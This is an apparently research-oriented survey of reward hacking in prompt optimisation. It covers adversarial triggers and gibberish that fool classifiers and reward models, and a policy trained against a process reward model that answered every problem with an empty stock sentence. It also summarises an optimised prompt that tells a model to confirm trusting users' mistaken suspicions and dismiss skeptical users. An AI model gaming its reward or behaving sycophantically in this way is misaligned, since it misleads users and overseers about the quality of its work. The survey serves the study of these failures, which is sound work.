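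The same triggers flipped about 41% of correct answers in classifiers built on BERT. Conventionally fine-tuned classifiers have a separate output layer in place of label words, and triggers designed for them flipped only about 9% of answers, compared with 7% for random words. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to conventional fine-tuning, which greatly changes the internal representation that the output layer reads, while a prompted classifier still relies on the pretrained model's word predictions. They also found that more training examples weakened the triggers. RLPrompt's RoBERTa gets no fine-tuning, so it is probably at least as vulnerable, although neither group tested this.

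A filter that deleted out-of-place words reduced the attack's success rate on one set of film reviews from 62.6% to 14.4%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 2.5 points. The filter would be awkward to use in prompt search because some odd-looking prompts are good. It may also miss the triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), which look natural to human readers and still cause errors.

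### Gibberish that reward models prefer to good answers

More recent tests target reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked two 8-billion-parameter models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One builds on Llama 3.1 and ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, and the other builds on Qwen3. They ran two versions of the attack, which trained a language model's weights by reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's scores, and did not require the resulting text to be readable. They then collected eight responses to each of 100 test questions and compared every response with GPT-5's answer to the same question.

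| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers, mean score | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens, mean score | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish from version 1, mean score | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish from version 2, mean score | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| Version 1 responses that beat GPT-5's answer | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Version 2 responses that beat GPT-5's answer | 100% | 92.9% |

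The winning responses consist of repeated fragments from several languages, scraps of program code and leftover tokens. Random tokens almost never beat GPT-5's answers, so the reward models do not simply overrate unfamiliar text. High-scoring gibberish is rare and took a long search to find. Against the Llama-based model, the attack's scores started at about −17 and rose slowly for 500 steps, then steeply. The attack scored eight responses to each of 64 questions at every step, or 768,000 responses over 1,500 steps, which is four times the number of prompts in RLPrompt's longer runs.

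The gibberish also had to be long. When Zhang and colleagues cut responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the score from the Llama-based model fell from more than +30 to about +7.

Zhang and colleagues did not try to harden either reward model, and they leave adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist such text, to future work. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested adversarial training in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using reward models and models that rank search results, though not against this gibberish. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Combining methods gave stronger protection, and language models trained with the hardened reward models showed less reward hacking.

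Tamber and colleagues tried up to about 131,000 candidates for each text they attacked (256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps) and found that smaller budgets could make a scorer look more robust than it was. RLPrompt uses a similar number of trials, 96,000 to 192,000, so a scorer that survives a few hundred attempts may still fail during a full prompt search.

### Readable errors

Besides gibberish, which a person can spot at a glance, reward models overrate text that looks like an ordinary answer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write poor but readable responses that fooled three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The largest, Nemotron-4 340B, gave unexpectedly high scores to some responses that lacked punctuation. The weaknesses differed from model to model, and attacks did not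 transfer between the two Nemotron models. By contrast, the word "nobody" had fooled three inference models all trained on the same dataset. A second scorer may therefore be a better check on the first if it was trained on different data.

In one example from *reWordBench* (2025), changing a few words reversed a top-ranked reward model's preference between two answers. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the damage from altered inputs by roughly half on one set of difficult chat questions. Tamber and colleagues also tested paraphrase training, but left it out of their combined method because it added little robustness. The results probably differ because Tamber and colleagues searched for the edits that raised the score most, which is a harder test than a fixed set of rewordings.

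### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the whole answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested three process reward models that score mathematics from 0 to 1. Two are Skywork models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) that estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. The third is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to locate the first error, and a solution's score is that of its worst step.

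Tiwari and colleagues began with simple edits to existing solutions, using the two larger models. Rewording, padding or shortening a solution should have little effect on its score, and these edits changed the mean by at most 0.04. Edits that damaged the reasoning had uneven effects. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's mean score by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the mean by 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. The results for swapping in an unrelated question are hard to interpret because the authors describe a heavy penalty from Skywork and almost none from Qwen, yet list mean drops of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

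The next test used gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American competition for school students. With the small Skywork model, the mean score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, and the same string raised the mean for eight flawed AIME 2025 solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's mean score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and Qwen's fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Qwen appeared to resist the attack, but the samples are tiny.

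The process reward model failed the next test, in which Tiwari and colleagues used its score as the reward for training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the AIME 2024 problems with reinforcement learning. They trained the language model's weights, not a prompt, and tracked its true accuracy alongside the reward.

| Scorer that supplied the reward | Reward during training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
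|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | reached 1.0 within 100 steps | fell to 0% |

With the Qwen scorer, the trained model gave the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reply offers no solution, so it contains no mathematical error that would lower the score. This also suggests that the earlier attack failed because it added tokens to flawed solutions without removing the flaws.

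The model trained against the Skywork scorer wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its mean reward on AIME 2025 problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward dropped to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but with accuracy this low it can hardly reflect correct reasoning. In the first test, rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.17 here. The two tests used different sizes of scorer, but the contrast suggests that style can have little effect on a scorer's ratings of ordinary text and still raise its ratings of text optimised against it.

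AIME is very hard for a language model of this size, so its reward was much more likely to rise through hacking than through real improvement. A stronger model might have raised its reward partly by solving more problems.

### Direct and indirect access to the classifier's input

How much of this applies to prompt search depends on what the search can put in front of the classifier. Write $C$ for the classifier, $p$ for the prompt, $x$ for the input and $y$ for an output of the task model $M$. The two arrangements are

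$$\text{direct: } C(p \oplus x) \qquad\qquad \text{indirect: } C(x, y),\quad y \sim M(p \oplus x)$$

A prompted classifier receives the prompt as part of its input text, so every trigger that fits the length limit is also a candidate prompt. The search can reach these triggers, and the reward formula and the labelled examples have to steer it away from them.

A prompt search usually has only indirect access to the scoring classifier. It chooses the prompt $p$, but the classifier reads the output $y$, which must be something the frozen task model produces under some prompt. Zhang et al. and Tiwari et al. removed that limit in their reinforcement-learning attacks by training the weights of the model that wrote the text. A five-token prompt is very unlikely to make GPT-2 produce 2,000 tokens of exactly the right gibberish, so the most spectacular failures are probably the least relevant to RLPrompt's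 style-transfer experiments.

A prompt search could find exploits that use readable text much more easily than ones that need unreadable text. An instruction-following model will leave out punctuation or answer every problem with the same stock sentence if the prompt tells it to. A search could find a plain-English prompt for either exploit without changing the model's weights. None of these experiments ran a prompt search against the scorers, so they don't show how often a search would find such prompts.

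The task model becomes a weaker barrier between the prompt search and the judge as it gets better at following instructions, because a long prompt can then dictate much of the output or include text for the model to copy. If a designer sends the judge the whole exchange, including the optimised prompt, the search can directly change part of the judge's input, even though the judge is supposed to score only the answer.

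## Training experiments: prompts learned by reinforcement against classifier rewards

Several groups have run full prompt searches against learned classifiers, mostly to find better prompts, but their results also contain some evidence about reward hacking. Many of the models are old. RLPrompt used GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both from 2019, and later experiments up to 2024 used task models of similar size.

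Deng and colleagues tested the piecewise part of their reward by training with and without it. They searched for five-token prompts for distilRoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa, on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two classes, and on AG's News. For each version of the reward, they ran five searches with different random seeds on the same few examples and measured validation accuracy every 50 steps. The searches with the piecewise reward found strong prompts more consistently and had higher average accuracy.

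This shows that the reward helped the search, but not that it prevented one-class collapse. Deng and colleagues did not report predictions by class. A collapsed prompt gets 50% on balanced film reviews and 25% on four balanced topics, but a prompt from a search that learned little can have the same accuracy. A lower average over five seeds could mean that one search collapsed or that all five did slightly worse. The validation sets were also small (32 reviews and 64 news articles), and Deng and colleagues tuned the multipliers on validation data, which may slightly favour the piecewise version.

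The description of the test doesn't specify which reward replaced the piecewise one. If the replacement was the plain margin, a large effect would be surprising, because standardisation leaves little difference between the two rewards. If it was the probability of the correct label, the four-topic result would fit the calculation that a margin penalises collapse when there are more than two classes.

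The final prompts remained accurate. With RoBERTa-large as the task model, five-token prompts reached 92.5% accuracy on the SST-2 test reviews and 80.2% on AG's News. The SST-2 result varied little with the choice of verbalizers. Separate searches with three different pairs, such as "bad" and "good", reached between 91.2% and 92.8%, compared with 76.8% to 82.8% for a handwritten prompt. The choice mattered more on AG's News, where accuracy was 77.6% with one set of topic words and 65.3% with another.

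### A high style score without the content

The style-transfer experiment uses a scoring classifier in the search. GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) rewrote restaurant and business reviews with the opposite sentiment, and Deng and colleagues kept the output with the highest sum of style and content scores out of 32. The table gives the results on a scale of 0 to 100. It includes two measures that were not part of the reward: fluency, which comes from a classifier that rates grammar, and BLEU, which counts the word sequences an output shares with a human rewrite.

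| Prompt | Content | Style | Fluency | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 6.6 |
| Five random tokens | 39.6 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 7.3 |
| Handwritten, average of three | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 19.2 |
| Handwritten, best of three | 72.1 | 94.8 | 91.6 | 23.9 |
| Learned, average of three | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 24.2 |

An empty prompt scores slightly better than the learned ones on style alone. GPT-2 continues the original review, and usually one of 32 continuations has the target sentiment. The style classifier may well be right about that continuation, and the problem is using style as the only measure of the task. Even a perfect style classifier would give a high score to a negative restaurant review followed by an unrelated cheerful remark, because the text does contain something cheerful.

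The learned prompts score 34.7 points higher than the empty prompt on content and 0.6 points lower on style. Nearly all of the reward that the search gained therefore came from the content term, and without that term the search would have had almost nothing to improve.

It is harder to tell from these scores whether the learned prompts actually did the task better, because the evaluation closely resembles the reward. Both use the same content measure. Both also score style with BERT-base classifiers, and the evaluation classifier's training data included the reward classifier's training data and the test set, so the two classifiers probably share errors.

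BLEU is a better check because it compares outputs with human rewrites and doesn't use a classifier. It was 6.6 with no prompt, averaged 19.2 with the handwritten prompts, and reached 24.2 with the learned ones. An output can also get a high BLEU score by copying most of the original review, but a plain copy would keep the wrong sentiment, so its style score should be low.

The most independent evidence comes from five graduate students who rated 100 outputs from each system on a scale of 1 to 5, with three ratings per output. The learned prompts averaged 4.68 for style and 4.41 for content, compared with 4.38 and 4.25 for handwritten prompts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement between raters and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35, which Deng and colleagues call fair. The ratings support an improvement over the handwritten prompts, though the gap in content is small. No one rated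 the empty prompt's outputs, so there is no human check on its style score of 94.8.

The best handwritten prompt scores about as well as the learned prompts. It presents the review after the words "Here is some text", then introduces a rewrite "which is more positive" or "more negative". Its style and content scores sum to 166.9, compared with 166.3 for the learned prompts. If the search had found a serious flaw in the scorers, it should have raised the sum well above what a plain instruction can reach. It did not, even though each run scored 48,000 or 96,000 sampled prompts (eight per step for 6,000 or 12,000 steps). This is fairly good evidence against large-scale hacking in this experiment, though the prompts were only five tokens long and the task model follows instructions poorly.

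A second task came closer to a harmful trade-off between style and meaning. GPT-2-xl had to convert modern English into Shakespeare's and back, and the classifier that supplied the style reward was trained on only 100 examples per style. Compared with handwritten prompts, the learned prompts raised the style score from 52.9 to 65.1 but lowered the content score from 58.8 to 51.8 and BLEU from 14.0 to 13.1. The rewarded sum of style and content therefore rose while both measures of preserved meaning fell, as happens when one term is easier to raise than the other.

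The evidence is too weak to call this reward hacking. The classifier used for the final style scores was trained on the full dataset, so the gain in style probably didn't come only from errors in the weaker classifier that supplied the reward. The drop in BLEU is also about as large as the variation between runs. Human raters judged only the sentiment task, so no one checked whether readers would accept this trade-off.

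### Qualities that the reward leaves out

RLPrompt's reward does not include a term for grammatical output. On the sentiment task, outputs from the learned prompts scored 89.5 on the fluency classifier, compared with 93.2 for handwritten prompts and 97.6 for no prompt. The learned prompts compared better on other measures. Their outputs had slightly better perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, than those from handwritten prompts (34.3 against 35.5). The students rated fluency at 4.80 for the learned prompts and 4.86 for the handwritten ones.

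Freezing the task model may have limited the loss of fluency. DiRR, an earlier system that trains GPT-2's own weights by reinforcement learning, got higher style and content scores than RLPrompt but only 75.6 for fluency, and the students also rated its fluency lower, at 4.64. Deng and colleagues suggest that a frozen model keeps more of its ability to write fluently. This is plausible, but the two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

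Choi and colleagues observed a similar pattern with PIN ("Prompts made INterpretable"), which changes how the search chooses tokens. For style transfer, they kept RLPrompt's reward, the sum of style and content scores, and used three sizes of OPT, a 2022 language model. PIN scored higher than RLPrompt on both style and content at every size. Its fluency score was higher at 125 million parameters (89.4 against 85.2), but lower at 350 million (83.4 against 85.3) and 1.3 billion (84.9 against 89.2).

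Choi and colleagues point out that the reward ignores fluency and that a search may be able to raise the reward by sacrificing it. The result at 1.3 billion parameters fits this. At 350 million the difference is well within the standard error, and at 125 million every measure improved. So optimising the reward better does not reliably harm the qualities it omits. Whether they improve or worsen depends on the model and the prompts found.

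In style transfer, Deng and colleagues standardise the reward separately for each input sentence, because some sentences need only a word or two changed and earn a high reward under almost any prompt. They compared searches with and without this step, using distilGPT-2 and five random seeds for each. Standardisation gave higher and steadier results. Without it, training broke down so easily that they had to rescale the raw rewards to get a usable comparison.

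But the curves in this comparison plot the validation reward, which is the proxy score on new sentences. They show that standardisation helps the search raise that score. If the scorers had a flaw the search could exploit, a more effective search would find it sooner, and the curves would look just as good. The same is true of the training curves that Choi and colleagues plot for PIN.

### Combining scores that conflict

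RLPrompt adds its style and content scores, so a one-point gain in style offsets a one-point loss in content, even when the content score is already low. In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when scores conflict. They use the term "objective collapse" for a prompt that raises some scores at the expense of the rest. This is different from one-class collapse. For example, the word "AWESOME" easily improves a sentiment score but ruins an imitation of Shakespeare.

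The simplest alternative is to multiply the scores. The empty prompt's style and content scores, 0.948 and 0.374, have a product of 0.35. The hypothetical output with scores of 0.60 and 0.70 ranked lower by the sum, but it ranks higher by the product, which is 0.42. The ranking changes because raising one score increases the product in proportion to the other score. Starting from the empty prompt's scores, one more point of content raises the product about two and a half times as much as one more point of style.

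Jafari and colleagues also tried the hypervolume, which plots each output as a point with its scores as coordinates and measures the region that all the points together cover. With two scores, a single output at 0.6 and 0.3 covers a rectangle of 0.18. This measure is sensitive to outliers. If nine outputs score 0.2 on both qualities and one scores 0.9 on both, the hypervolume is 0.81, all of it due to the one good output, while the average product of the scores is only 0.117. Ten outputs at 0.6 on both would get 0.36 by either measure, so the batch with nine bad outputs has the higher hypervolume. If the exceptional output scored well because the scorers made a mistake, that mistake determines the reward for the whole batch.

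Their last method, multiple gradient descent, keeps the scores separate and looks for a change to the prompt writer that improves every score at once.

Jafari and colleagues compared the four approaches using a prompt writer with the same design as RLPrompt's. One task was to turn modern English into Shakespearean English with positive sentiment. The scores came from BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning), a style classifier and a sentiment classifier.

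| Reward | Content | Style | Sentiment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 | 45.7 |
| Product | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 | 42.5 |
| Hypervolume | 25.4 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 44.0 |
| Multiple gradient descent | 22.4 | 66.5 | 38.1 | 42.3 |

Averaging gave the highest mean and the lowest content score. Taking the product instead raised content by 15 points but lowered style by 21.5 and sentiment by 3. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each quality matters to the user. If the goal is to rewrite a given sentence, the product is the safer choice, because averaging's content score of 19.6 probably means that most of the original sentence is gone.

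The second task was translation from German with a reward for positive sentiment. Jafari and colleagues chose this reward to create a conflict, since a faithful translation of a gloomy sentence should stay gloomy. The methods hardly differed, with content scores between 31.2 and 33.0 and BLEU between 30.5 and 32.0. The hypervolume method produced the most positive sentiment (48.7) and scored lowest on both measures of accuracy.

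The reported scores come from the same models that supplied the reward, so the comparison shows how each formula divides up the proxy score but does not independently measure quality. Multiplying the scores also does not protect against an output that a classifier wrongly rates highly. A mistaken high score on one term even increases the reward for every gain on the other terms.

### Images: a price for relevance

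A different way of combining scores is to set a threshold for one of them. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, did this in Promptist, a system that rewrites a user's request so that an image generator produces a more attractive picture. The task model was Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the prompt writer was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, both long out of date. GPT-2 first learned from 360,000 pairs of plain and elaborate prompts, and then from reinforcement learning with this reward:

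$$R = \left[A(\text{new}) - A(\text{original})\right] + \min(20\,C - 5.6,\ 0) - \text{KL penalty}$$

Here $A$ is the image's score from an aesthetic predictor trained on people's ratings of photographs. $C$ is the similarity between the new image and the user's original words, as measured by CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. The KL penalty discourages the prompt writer from moving far from its starting behaviour.

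The relevance term is zero once $C$ reaches 0.28, so a very literal image earns no extra reward. Below 0.28, each drop of 0.01 in similarity lowers the reward by 0.2, and a gain of one aesthetic point offsets a drop of 0.05. On requests from real users, the original wording averaged 5.47 for aesthetics and 0.28 for similarity, while Promptist's rewrites averaged 6.26 and 0.26. By these rounded figures, the rewrites raised the aesthetic term by about 0.8 and lowered the relevance term by about 0.4. The net gain is consistent with the overall improvement of 0.36 that Hao and colleagues report.

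The search did what the formula rewarded, so the question is whether the formula struck the right balance between relevance and aesthetics. People who had elaborated their own requests on the same site also ended up with a relevance score of 0.26, with an aesthetic score of only 5.87. Users evidently accept some loss of relevance for a better-looking picture, so Promptist's trade-off looks ordinary.

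Hao and colleagues noticed that very long rewrites occasionally produced pleasing but misleading images, especially when the user had entered only a short label. Such images score highly without fulfilling the request, and they are the closest these training experiments come to documented reward hacking. Hao and colleagues responded by randomly varying the maximum length between 15 and 75 tokens during training, so that the prompt-writing model would not explore only long rewrites. They don't report how often misleading images appeared before or after this change.

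The rewrites also follow a formula. The system keeps "The roof is wet from the rain" and adds "intricate, elegant, highly detailed, digital painting" and several similar phrases, so someone who wanted a photograph would get a painting. Hao and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards artwork and trace it to the human-written prompts that the system first learned from.

Adding one set of stock phrases to every request produced over a third of Promptist's gain in reward. On a set of ordinary image captions, adding "digital painting, intricate, fantasy" raised the average reward from −0.38 to −0.20, while Promptist raised it to 0.10. The choice of phrases mattered, since adding "highly detailed, elegant, smooth" lowered the average to −0.41. The rest of Promptist's gain required rewrites that suited the individual request.

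To check the learned scores, three annotators ranked pairs of images by how pleasing they were. They generally preferred images from Promptist's prompts to those from the original requests, with a smaller advantage over human-engineered prompts. The aesthetic scores have the same order, which supports the predictor. But the evaluation included no human judgement of relevance, the quality that the search was reducing.

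### Why the learned prompts are gibberish

RLPrompt's prompts look nothing like instructions. One for sentiment transfer is "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", and one that classifies news with about 80% accuracy is "imentariesariesaryary". To test how readability affects performance, Deng and colleagues limited each token to the 20 that GPT-2 ranks most likely after the preceding ones. The prompts' perplexity dropped from about 254,000 to 82. In style transfer, the content score fell from 72.1 to 52.4, while the style score rose slightly to about 96.

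One of the readable prompts, "I love my life (", clearly encourages positive text and does nothing to preserve the subject of a review. The rewarded sum fell from 166.3 to about 149, so the search had found a worse prompt by its own measure, even though the outcome resembles hacking of the style classifier. Readable prompts can still work well. The best handwritten prompt is readable and performs as well as the learned ones, but it is much longer than five tokens, so a search limited to five tokens and 20 choices for each could not have found it.

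Choi and colleagues attribute the gibberish largely to errors in RLPrompt's prompt writer rather than to the task model. The prompt writer has to estimate the value of every token in its vocabulary. In their version, the network computes estimates for 50,272 tokens from just 768 numbers, so it cannot fit them all. Training concentrates on tokens the prompt writer already uses often, so errors remain large for the thousands it rarely tries. Some of these get estimates that are far too high, and the search keeps trying them.

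At each step, PIN considers only the 10,000 of these tokens that are most likely under an ordinary language model and ignores the other 80%. It also changes how values are turned into probabilities, so that low-valued tokens get a probability of exactly zero, whereas RLPrompt gives every token some chance.

PIN kept RLPrompt's classification reward and averaged 82.8% accuracy over seven tasks, against 81.6% for RLPrompt. Most of the difference came from AG's News (82.6% against 77.5%) and a task on subjective sentences, and RLPrompt did better on customer reviews. PIN's prompts are only somewhat more natural. Its prompt for one set of film reviews was "This language delivery feels consistently", and for another "Total grade absolutely utterly totally". Still, a mild restriction made the prompts more readable without lowering average accuracy, which means much of the strangeness was unnecessary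 for the task. Choi and colleagues don't report predictions by class either.

RLPrompt's strings also have some ordinary meaning. Deng and colleagues noticed that words such as "absolutely" and "downright" kept appearing, and tested them in handwritten prompts. Putting "Absolutely" before the blank gave 91.7% accuracy on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, close to the 92.5% of the learned five-token prompts, and 87.8% with GPT-2-large. Extending it to "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute" raised accuracy by one point with RoBERTa but lowered it by 14 points with GPT-2. A strong adverb helps both models classify sentiment, while the extra words seem to help only RoBERTa.

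Gibberish is more worrying when the prompt goes directly into the scorer. Choi and colleagues also searched for eight-token captions that CLIP rates as similar to a given picture. CLIP receives no other text, so the search fully controls what is compared with the picture. They then used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can read images, to rate captions for 30 pictures from 1 to 5 on relevance and on readability.

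On the three sets of pictures, PIN's captions averaged between 3.3 and 4.5 for relevance, and captions from PEZ, a gradient-based method, averaged between 2.5 and 3.3. Every RLPrompt caption got 1 on both questions. RLPrompt had raised CLIP's similarity score by search, but the separate evaluator rated its captions completely irrelevant. This is the strongest disagreement between a learned score and a separate evaluator in any of these experiments.

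Two things weaken this result as proof of hacking. First, RLPrompt also did worse than PIN on the proxy itself, the CLIP score, and there are no ratings of its starting captions for comparison. Second, GPT-4V answered both questions in one reply, so it may have rated unreadable captions low for relevance because it could not understand them. The RLPrompt captions failed as descriptions for people, but the captions are also meant to make an image generator reproduce the picture. Such generators often process prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so a string that is meaningless to a reader may still work for that purpose.

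### Rewards from known answers

*PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025) uses a more recent model and removes the learned scorer from the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, released in 2024, is both the prompt writer and the frozen task model. The prompt writer reasons about the task before writing a full instruction. For classification, an answer earns one point if it is a valid label and another if it is the correct one. The prompt writer also receives a small reward for keeping its reply in the required format.

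This reward does not depend on confidence. On two balanced classes, a collapsed prompt scores an average of 1.5 points per answer, 1 for format and 0.5 for accuracy. Another prompt scores higher if its share of valid answers plus its accuracy exceeds 1.5. A prompt with 95% valid answers and 70% accuracy scores 1.65. If only 75% of its answers were valid, because the model kept adding explanations, it would score 1.45, less than the collapsed prompt. The point for format therefore creates a small risk of collapse early in training, which ends once the model has learned to reply with only a label.

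PRL averaged 82.1% accuracy over seven classification tasks, compared with 75.6% for handwritten instructions and 81.1% for the best competing search method. During training, the prompts began to include invented examples, such as a labeled line from a review, though the reward did not require them. Removing the examples lowered accuracy at classifying sentences as subjective or objective from 78.0% to 66.8%, and lowered accuracy on three sentiment tasks by 0.4 to 1.4 points. These accuracies were measured on test data, so the examples did improve classification.

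The summarisation results are less secure because Batorski and colleagues used ROUGE as both the reward and the reported outcome. ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so it is a proxy for quality even though it involves no classifier. PRL raised the score for single words from 32.8 with a handwritten prompt to 42.5, but some of that gain could come from matching the length and phrasing of the references without capturing more of the conversation.

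Earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve during reinforcement learning even when the reward carries little information, so Batorski and colleagues repeated the summarisation search with a Llama model instead of Qwen as the prompt writer. The score was similar, at 43.7. This makes it less likely that the gain was peculiar to Qwen's training, but it doesn't test whether the summaries were better.

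They also tested the published RLPrompt prompts on a newer model, apparently the same Qwen. They took the most probable verbalizer as the answer, as Deng and colleagues had done, and kept the best result from three ways of arranging prompt and input. RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 63.9% over the seven tasks, compared with 80.4% for PRL's. On the RoBERTa model they were made for, RLPrompt's prompts had scored 92.5% on SST-2 and 80.2% on AG's News, but on the newer model they scored 83.0% and 65.1%.

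The comparison favours PRL because its prompts came from a search on Qwen itself, but it still limits Deng and colleagues' finding that gibberish prompts transfer to other models. Their tests covered only RoBERTa and GPT-2 in various sizes, and in style transfer the handwritten prompts already outperformed the transferred ones on the two largest versions of GPT-2. Only part of what the search found was useful to language models in general, and the rest was specific to a small model that fills in blanks.

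## Comparative experiments: prompts rewritten by language models and scored by judges

Prompt search has changed since RLPrompt. PRL's prompt writer produces full instructions, but *RLPE* (2026) points out that it writes them from a description of the task, without observing the task model's behaviour. In TextGrad and GEPA, a language model also reads the task model's failures before rewriting the prompt. The scorer has often changed too, with a judge grading or comparing the outputs where a task has no answer key.

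The judge's comments could speed up hacking if they reveal its errors. But the search also has to record its findings in text, which might make an exploit easier for people to notice.

### GEPA's loop

GEPA starts with a simple prompt, a set of tasks, a scoring function and a budget of trial runs. It splits the tasks into a feedback set, from which the rewriting model learns, and a selection set. After scoring the starting prompt on every task in the selection set, it repeats these steps:

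1. GEPA picks a parent prompt from its pool.
2. It runs the parent on a small random batch from the feedback set and records the inputs, outputs and reasoning. If the system uses several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and one for the final answer, GEPA revises them in turn.
3. The scoring function returns a number for each run, plus any text it generated on the way, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed rubric items.
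4. A language model reads all of this, works out which instructions caused the failures, and writes a new version.
5. If the new version beats its parent on the same batch, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.

In some rounds, GEPA combines two existing prompts instead of rewriting one. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

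To choose a parent, GEPA finds the prompts with the top score on each selection task and removes any that another prompt beats or matches on every task. It then draws from the rest, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the top score. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
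| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 50% |
| Prompt B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 25% |
| Prompt C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.325 | 25% |

Prompt C scores poorly on average, but GEPA still builds on it a quarter of the time because it scores highest on one task. This keeps unusual ideas available to the search, but it would also keep an exploit available if its 1.0 on that task came from a scorer's error.

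The selection set guards against overfitting but not against reward hacking, because the same function scores both sets.

GEPA's prompts tend to be long and specific. For one system that answers questions by searching twice, Agrawal and colleagues began with a single line asking for a search query. A person can see what the optimiser learned by reading the final prompt, which tells the model to use the second search to look for what the first one missed and not to paraphrase the question. It gives the population of the Madeira archipelago as an example of a good target.

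### Prompts that state the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether a person could spot an exploit by reading the optimized prompt. They used GEPA to optimize prompts in three environments with intentionally flawed rewards. For comparison, they also trained models' weights on the same tasks with reinforcement learning.

Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, half of which come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. A model is rewarded for following the hint where there is one and for answering correctly elsewhere. A model that exploits this perfectly gets the full reward with only half its answers right, while one that answers everything correctly gets half the reward. A program can compute this reward by comparing the chosen letters with a list, so the environment provides no direct evidence about learned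 classifiers.

In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users present mistaken or speculative ideas, and notes from earlier conversations show whether each user follows AI advice uncritically or checks it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users, although an honest assistant would correct both kinds. The judge is presumably a language model, since it has to grade free text for agreement. But even a judge that made no mistakes would reward the same behaviour, because the flaw is in the reward criterion. This environment is therefore at most indirect evidence about reward hacking against learned classifiers.

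Word Chain is the only case in which the exploit works by misleading a learned scorer. The model links words through common phrases, as in rock, roll, dice ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then has to criticise its own links. A language-model grader reads this self-criticism when deciding whether to accept the links. If the model admits that a link is weak, the grader may reject it, so the model can score higher by insisting that all its links are sound. The grader's verdict is the proxy score, which can therefore rise even when the links are no better.

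The optimised prompts usually stated the exploit. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy is recognisably harmful even to a reader who doesn't know how the reward works. It tells the model to search the notes for signs of trust. If the user consults doctors or lawyers, or checks facts, the model should explain the suspicion as a delusion or a reaction to stress. If the user acts on advice without review, the model should confirm the suspicion and support it with technical language.

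In all three environments, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking also described it. The models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their hacking less consistently in their written reasoning, even when they hacked at similar rates. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks on which a model can hack without reasoning about it first, so the comparison favours the prompts.

To remove the exploit, they have a language model delete the passages of the prompt that describe unwanted behaviour. The task model then uses the edited prompt without further search. This reduced hacking and improved true performance, because the prompts also contained legitimate advice on finding good answers and structuring responses. The edit loses any reward that depended on the exploit, so the proxy score can't be used to judge whether the edit worked.

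In a shortened version of the sycophancy prompt, the edit removed the instructions to sort users and to confirm suspicions. It kept the advice to point out the lack of scientific evidence, cite psychology or fatigue, and recommend steps such as therapy. This advice suits an environment where all the users' ideas are mistaken or speculative. In other environments, a user with a well-founded suspicion might get the same response, so removing the exploit does not make the rest of the prompt safe to use there.

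### PrefPO and "prompt hacking"

Unlike Biddulph and Carroll, who planted the flaws they studied, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, looked for hacking in searches on existing benchmarks. Their method, PrefPO, takes two prompts from a pool and has GPT-4o respond to both. GPT-5 judges which response better meets a set of written criteria and explains its choice, then rewrites the losing prompt using that explanation. The judge sees only the responses, so a prompt can't win by including a favourable description of itself.

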